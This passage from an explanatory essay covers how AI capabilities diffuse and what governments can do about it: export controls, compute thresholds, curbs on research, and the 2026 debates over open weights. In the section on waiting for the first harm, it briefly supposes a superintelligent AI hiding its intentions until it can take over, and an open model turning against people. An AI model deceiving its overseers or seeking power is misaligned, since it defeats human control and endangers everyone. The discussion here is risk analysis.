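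The test has weaknesses. Raschka's index isn't the one METR used, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills is close to what the calculation predicts for a leader that is pulling away. More importantly, the test covers only released models. If the leaders use their unreleased models to make the next ones, and release each only when its successor is ready, the lag among released models can stay constant while the lag behind the unreleased ones grows.

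Measuring a lag by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level can also mislead when the two improve at different rates. If two developers start level and one improves twice as fast as the other, after a year the slower one has reached the level its rival passed six months earlier. By this measure it is six months behind, but at its own rate it needs another year to reach its rival's current level.

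### Why followers may still catch up

An opposing argument is that followers win in the end, because extra compute eventually brings smaller and smaller gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) examines when this is true. It compares a frontier developer, which spends more on compute every year, with a developer on a small fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the second developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

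Whether the gap between the leader and the follower closes depends on how performance is measured. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on an exam, the gap eventually shrinks to zero, because a leader at 99% can barely improve while the follower still can. On a measure without a limit, the gap lasts unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

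The same pair of models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model must get every step right. If it fails at each step with a small probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

A model with an error rate of 0.2% per step can complete tasks of about 350 steps, and one with an error rate of 0.1% can complete tasks of about 690. The second model handles tasks about twice as long, even though the two score nearly the same on a test of single steps, at 99.8% and 99.9%.

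Suppose that each year cheaper chips and shared methods multiply everyone's effective compute by four, and the leader also triples its spending. Following Fogelson and colleagues, assume the error rate halves with every 90-fold increase in effective compute. Both developers start with an error rate of 1 in arbitrary units.

| Year | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference | Leader's task length relative to the follower's |
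|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 times |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 30 times |

The difference in error rates grows for the first three and a half years, then shrinks to half its peak by about the tenth year. The ratio of task lengths never stops growing. LeCun expects many groups to have comparable systems, and this could therefore turn out to be true for work that a person checks every hour but not for work that an AI does alone for a month.

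In chess, followers caught up. In 1997 a computer needed special hardware to beat Garry Kasparov, and now any cheap phone can beat the world champion. Stronger programs still exist, but a person who only wants to beat human players doesn't need them. Dangerous abilities may work the same way if causing harm depends on reaching a certain level of ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It did this despite being six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's measure of cyber skills.

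Catching up on a measure of performance doesn't help when rewards go to whoever is best. For example, a trading firm whose AI is 0.1% more accurate than everyone else's may take most of the profit. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their framework for this reason.

They simplify mainly by assuming that all developers share improvements in methods and hardware. They acknowledge that a company may keep some of its innovations secret, which would slow the followers down. As long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, followers still catch up in the long run on any measure with a limit, even if the leader's AI speeds up its research enormously, because the leader can't go past the limit either. But the slower the shared progress, the longer this takes. If followers' effective compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, they would need twenty years to reach the error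 rate that the table gives them after ten. In the meantime, the leader would have a much better model and could use it for anything, including research it doesn't share.

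## Controlling hardware, ideas or released models: policy from 2022 to 2026

If discoveries in AI spread no matter what their owners do, a government that fears dangerous AI has to decide what it can still control. It can restrict the chips that developers train on, the research they share, or the models they release. Chips are the easiest of the three to count and stop at a border, and the United States began with them.

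### Chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse to grant them. The rule covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 the department stopped considering how fast chips exchanged data, which brought the H800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20.

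In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes three groups of countries: close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most others faced limits, and rivals such as China could buy practically none. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

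The government has since loosened the controls on China as well. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering, case by case, sales of chips up to the level of the H200, which is much faster than the H20. More advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remained off limits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that in July an official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

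The accusation doesn't settle whether the controls work. If it is true, banned chips are getting past the controls, but Moonshot considered them worth the trouble of obtaining. If it is false, Moonshot came within about three months of the frontier without them. Some evidence also suggests that China can do without Nvidia. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, entirely on Huawei chips.

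Training one good model takes far fewer chips than running it for customers worldwide, though. Moonshot said in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its GPUs to the limit, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Export controls may therefore limit how much AI China can use more than they limit how good its best model is. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many AI agents it can assign to research. Bostrom's point that hardware becomes decisive when everyone shares the ideas is a reason to keep export controls even if no American secret lasts long.

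### Counting operations

Governments have also used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, but nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law it passed in September 2025.

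A fixed threshold covers less as methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. The price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's money buys, and the quality of the methods determines how much performance those operations produce. When hardware gets cheaper or methods improve, it costs less to reach a given level of performance, and a given budget reaches a higher level. They call these the access effect and the performance effect.

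As an example of the access effect, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the developers with the most money also benefit from the performance effect, so they stay ahead and are normally the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes $10^{26}$ operations with today's methods. Suppose also that budgets stay constant and everyone's methods become six times as efficient each year, which is close to one estimate from the previous research. The table shows each developer's effective compute, and the capability appears when this reaches $10^{26}$.

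| Time | Frontier company | Mid-sized company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10^{26}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| After 2.6 years | $10^{28}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| After 5.1 years | $10^{30}$ | $10^{28}$ | $10^{26}$ |

The mid-sized company gets the capability after 2.6 years, when the frontier company is already ahead by a factor of 100, or about 1,700 if it triples its spending every year. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the few developers with the most compute addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". A government can prepare after the first developer discovers a capability and before it spreads to careless or malicious people.

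In practice this period is much shorter than in the table. Developers in the model use only what they train themselves, but when a company releases its weights, the university group doesn't have to wait five years. The best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the frontier. However, everybody in the model also has the same methods, and secrecy would make the period longer.

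#### How quickly a threshold erodes

At a sixfold gain each year, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations takes $10^{26}/6^2$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$, two years later. It would then fall below not only the American threshold but also the European one, which is ten times lower. The result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency gains:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until $10^{25}$ is enough |
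|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.1 years |
| 2.8 times | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 months |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that some methods help only with a lot of compute, so the same gain may not be available at every scale. If half of a 36-fold gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from methods that don't help below $10^{26}$ operations, the smaller developer gains only a factor of six and needs $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The threshold still becomes less effective over time, but more slowly than one would estimate from a single yearly figure.

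A regulator can't fix this just by updating the threshold, because the two effects require opposite changes. If it wants to keep covering everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold every year and supervise more and more developers. Covering only the most advanced models means raising the threshold, and no longer supervising models as capable as those it once considered dangerous. The right choice depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, or in being ahead of everybody else's defenses.

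Reasoning models cause another problem, because part of their performance comes from compute they use while answering. Caputo doubts that the AI Act's phrase about compute used for *training* covers that compute. Cloud companies could report large amounts of computing of any kind, but they would have to find out what their customers were doing. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations is a bigger problem for the American threshold, because some of those models were at the frontier.

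Some dangerous models were small from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that training the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They add that similar tools for biological design might help someone develop a weapon. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that people could run harmful campaigns on modest hardware with models of under 30 billion parameters.

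A threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to examine first than for defining which are dangerous. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

### Restricting ideas

If better methods erode every limit on compute, a government might try to restrict the methods. Caputo advises against this except in a few extremely narrow and dangerous areas. Regulators would struggle to know which ideas to restrict. Making researchers register promising ideas would burden all of them, and a government could abuse the power to decide what they may discuss. He also expects the restrictions to fail, because researchers often reproduce a result from very little information, as DeepSeek did with o1.

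The closest precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. Although the law covered a narrow subject and the government had few experts to watch, a determined journalist still got the information by working with public sources.

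Secrecy would be harder to impose on AI. If progress consists of twenty inventions that each reduce the compute needed by a sixth, suppressing one of them hardly slows anybody down, and suppressing most of them means supervising the whole field. If a few large inventions matter most, a regulator has fewer targets but must recognize them early. In 2017, it would have had to recognize that the transformer, a method for translating text, was the invention to classify.

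Caputo suggests that intellectual property law might give governments a milder form of control. For example, a government could buy the patent on a dangerous method, which would reward the inventor while letting the government decide who may use it. But a patent application publicly describes the invention, and a patent has no force in countries that didn't grant it, so an American patent might restrain American companies but would reveal the method to everyone else.

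#### Guarded laboratories and treaties

Others think the stakes justify much stronger measures. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Aschenbrenner had argued for government security along similar lines. A guarded laboratory needs only to keep its own recent discoveries from leaking, not to censor the whole field, and the experience of 1940 suggests this can work for a while if rivals don't know what they are missing.

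The plan's weakness is that it gives the government the monopoly that OpenAI's founders had feared. It also doesn't stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently, and a rival that learns of the program learns that its goal is probably achievable. Flyorov drew a similar conclusion after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop the race instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, put large groups of chips under international monitoring, and restrict research that makes AI more efficient. The treaty would restrict research because a cap on compute alone would soon fail. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, $10^{24}$ operations would do what $10^{26}$ do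 now after 2.6 years. If restrictions cut the growth to 1.2 times a year, the same hundredfold gain would take about 25 years.

This is the most consistent proposal for people who believe both that superintelligence would be catastrophic and that small inventions accumulate. It is also the most demanding, because governments would have to police research that needs only a small cluster of computers. Monitoring chips would help by making large experiments difficult, since some methods show their value only at that scale. But people could still come up with ideas and test them on small models, where many useful methods already work.

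A milder version now has support inside the industry. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not commit anyone to using those tools to slow down.

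### American policy on released models

Biden's 2023 order asked for a study of releasing model weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in July 2024. The study compared the risks of open weights with those already posed by closed models and other technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. But it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

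The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they help start-ups, researchers and companies that can't send sensitive data to an outside provider. The administration wanted American open models to become a standard around the world, but left each developer to decide whether to release one.

In 2026 the US government began to take much more interest in what companies release. A June executive order lets it access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). A month later, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, officials were deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House said it doesn't approve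 private companies' releases.

#### The July letter

Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026 and nearly matched the performance of American closed models at a much lower price. Within days, officials were again discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. They considered security warnings, limits on government purchases, and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a license. The Commerce Department had examined the Entity List option a year earlier.

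The industry replied on July 24 with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 organizations. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organizations by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*.

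The letter mainly argues that open weights let organizations use AI without depending on one provider, and give defenders against cyberattacks models comparable to those of the attackers. It also argues that open weights let many people look for faults, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure". The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, to pay for shared data and tools, and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

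Most of the signatories would profit from this policy. 吕 (2026) notes in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and that investors would have to spend more on start-ups if each had to train a model from scratch. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it makes the 270 signatures weaker evidence of expert agreement.

Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought barring American companies from using Chinese models would achieve little, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). According to The Next Web (2026), he wanted export controls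 on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The last of these could amount to a ban on some releases, so Amodei's position, though consistent, restricts more than his denial might suggest. Tests of a closed model can take its safeguards into account, but users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a sensible tester would have to measure what the model can do without them. If frontier models can all help with serious cyberattacks, no open model near the frontier would pass.

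#### The exemption

On August 4 the White House showed AI companies how its tests would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework was voluntary and exempted American open-weight models. Xinhua reports that it applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that the government might include open models later if they became more capable. The White House didn't intend to publish the framework.

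The exemption is backwards as a safety policy, because testing a model before release matters most when the release is permanent. Its best defense is that American open models were well behind the frontier, so the government had probably already seen closed models with the same abilities. This defense gets weaker as those open models get closer to the frontier.

Washington did not ban Chinese models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put none of their developers on the Entity List over distillation. It relied on narrower measures, including support for American competitors and limits on government purchases, while companies improved their own defenses against distillation. But its support for open weights also had limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out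 that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork because outsiders can inspect the models. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must assess the dangers whether they sell access or give the weights away. Europe therefore comes closer than the United States to the rule that Amodei wants, though its main test for systemic risk is still the amount of compute.

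Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to follow rules on their content and training data, and many must register with the authorities. The government also promotes open-source AI, and Chinese companies release their models' weights worldwide.

Releasing models for download suits a country short of chips. Foreign customers run Kimi on their own hardware, so Moonshot can gain users without having enough chips to serve them. Chinese experts told the state-owned Global Times that an American ban on Chinese models would expose weaknesses in the US AI industry and wouldn't stop China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

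Caputo thinks China's regulators may be the best prepared for a world with many capable developers, because they have kept a registry of algorithms since 2021. American and European rules work best when a handful of companies lead, so China's regulators could have an advantage if ideas keep spreading. But their registry was built more to control what citizens read than to find dangerous capabilities.

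### Concentrated power, irreversible release and resilience

The strongest case for openness is about power. Its proponents, including LeCun, usually warn that a few companies could control everyone's access to information. Governments can restrict access too. In 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable when the US government briefly placed export controls on them. No one could have taken away a model that customers had already downloaded. For a foreign hospital, a newspaper critical of the president or a company with a powerful competitor, this is a serious reason to prefer open weights, even if they are somewhat less capable.

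The case for restriction is that a release can't be undone. A company that waits six months deprives users of six months of benefits, but it can still publish afterwards. The argument is good for a model well ahead of every open competitor. It weakens as others catch up, because holding back a model that a Chinese company will match in four months delays the danger by only four months. Each developer can then reason, as Joliot did in 1939, that others will publish anyway, and there is no delay unless they all agree to one.

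A third position puts less weight on who has the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect rapid progress. But they think people and organizations will adapt to it slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. They urge governments to reform their institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

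Resilience means making an attack fail, or do less damage, whichever model the attacker used. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and that developers can use their best models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. These measures also work against stolen and foreign models, which American licensing rules cannot reach.

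But resilience measures need time and a workable defense. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had received the update, and the obvious remedy is to deliver updates faster. Biology is harder, since a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even in a good case. Resilience would fail against Bostrom's example of a cheap pathogen with no affordable protection. Even so, someone who expects capabilities to spread should want most of these defenses regardless of what happens to open weights, because restrictions only delay the need for them.

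### Waiting for the first harm

Scott Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's openness ten years earlier, now describes himself as neutral on open weights. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that he had once expected anyone with an open model to become a frontier laboratory. Today someone with an open model can use it but can't improve on it without enormous computing power. The difference between using a model and improving on it will matter less if open models become good enough to do AI research, though their users would still need chips for experiments.

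Alexander thought an open model might turn against people, but he estimated that closed models were about six months ahead. If the makers of closed models could control them, he reasoned, they would have half a year to warn everyone and prepare. He thought criminals were a bigger problem, and expected that open models would eventually help them do something terrible enough to make governments ban open weights. He preferred to wait for that, because he thought people hate preparing for disasters and overreact after them. He expected safety advocates who demanded a ban before then to use up their influence and lose.

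He argued that this wait is tolerable because harms will grow gradually. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a government will panic when an attack that would have killed one person kills two. He wouldn't apply this argument to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it could win.

Alexander himself raised the best objection, that attacks may be too rare to provide a warning in time. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If attempts happen twice a year on average, the chance of none in those three years is 0.2%. If they happen once every five years, it is 55%. Both rates are invented, but they show that his argument is much better for hacking, which happens constantly, than for bioterrorism.

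If a ban comes only after the first attack, everyone who downloaded the model that made the attack possible will also still have it, along with any better models released while legislators debated. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the first harmful model is far less dangerous than the ones a ban would stop. That is likely if capabilities grow gradually and governments act within months, but less likely if open models improve several times over before a law takes effect.

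### Rules before and after experience

Whether governments can safely wait before acting depends on how AI progresses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three things that normally push companies to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for damage, and regulators set standards. The first two work after something has gone wrong. If progress is gradual, early accidents are usually small enough to survive and learn from, so customers, courts and legislators can correct each generation of products before much more powerful ones arrive.

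Sudden progress undermines markets and liability as checks on AI companies. A company whose system is years ahead of everyone else's might gain so much from it that customers' opinions hardly matter, and courts can't undo a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues conclude that when progress is sudden, rules set in advance, such as industry standards or international oversight, may work better.

Liability also has a weakness whether progress is sudden or gradual, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $500 million. It won't voluntarily spend $1 billion to remove the risk, though doing so would spare society ten times that amount in expected damage. If the same company instead risks many accidents costing $100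 million each, it can pay for all of them, so it has good reason to prevent them.

Regulators who set rules in advance have to guess. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient. The $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ thresholds were reasonable guesses, but they fit the technology of 2023 better than that of 2026. Gradual progress is therefore a reason to keep rules modest and revise them often, while a credible chance of a sudden jump justifies having some strict rules ready before anyone knows exactly what they should require.

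The incremental view therefore seems to favor learning from experience, but only if institutions learn faster than the technology changes. Askell and colleagues note that progress can be continuous and still too rapid for regulation and liability. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows elevenfold in the two years a major law might take. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows a hundredfold. Each step could be small, and legislators would still be voting on rules for systems that had been replaced long before.
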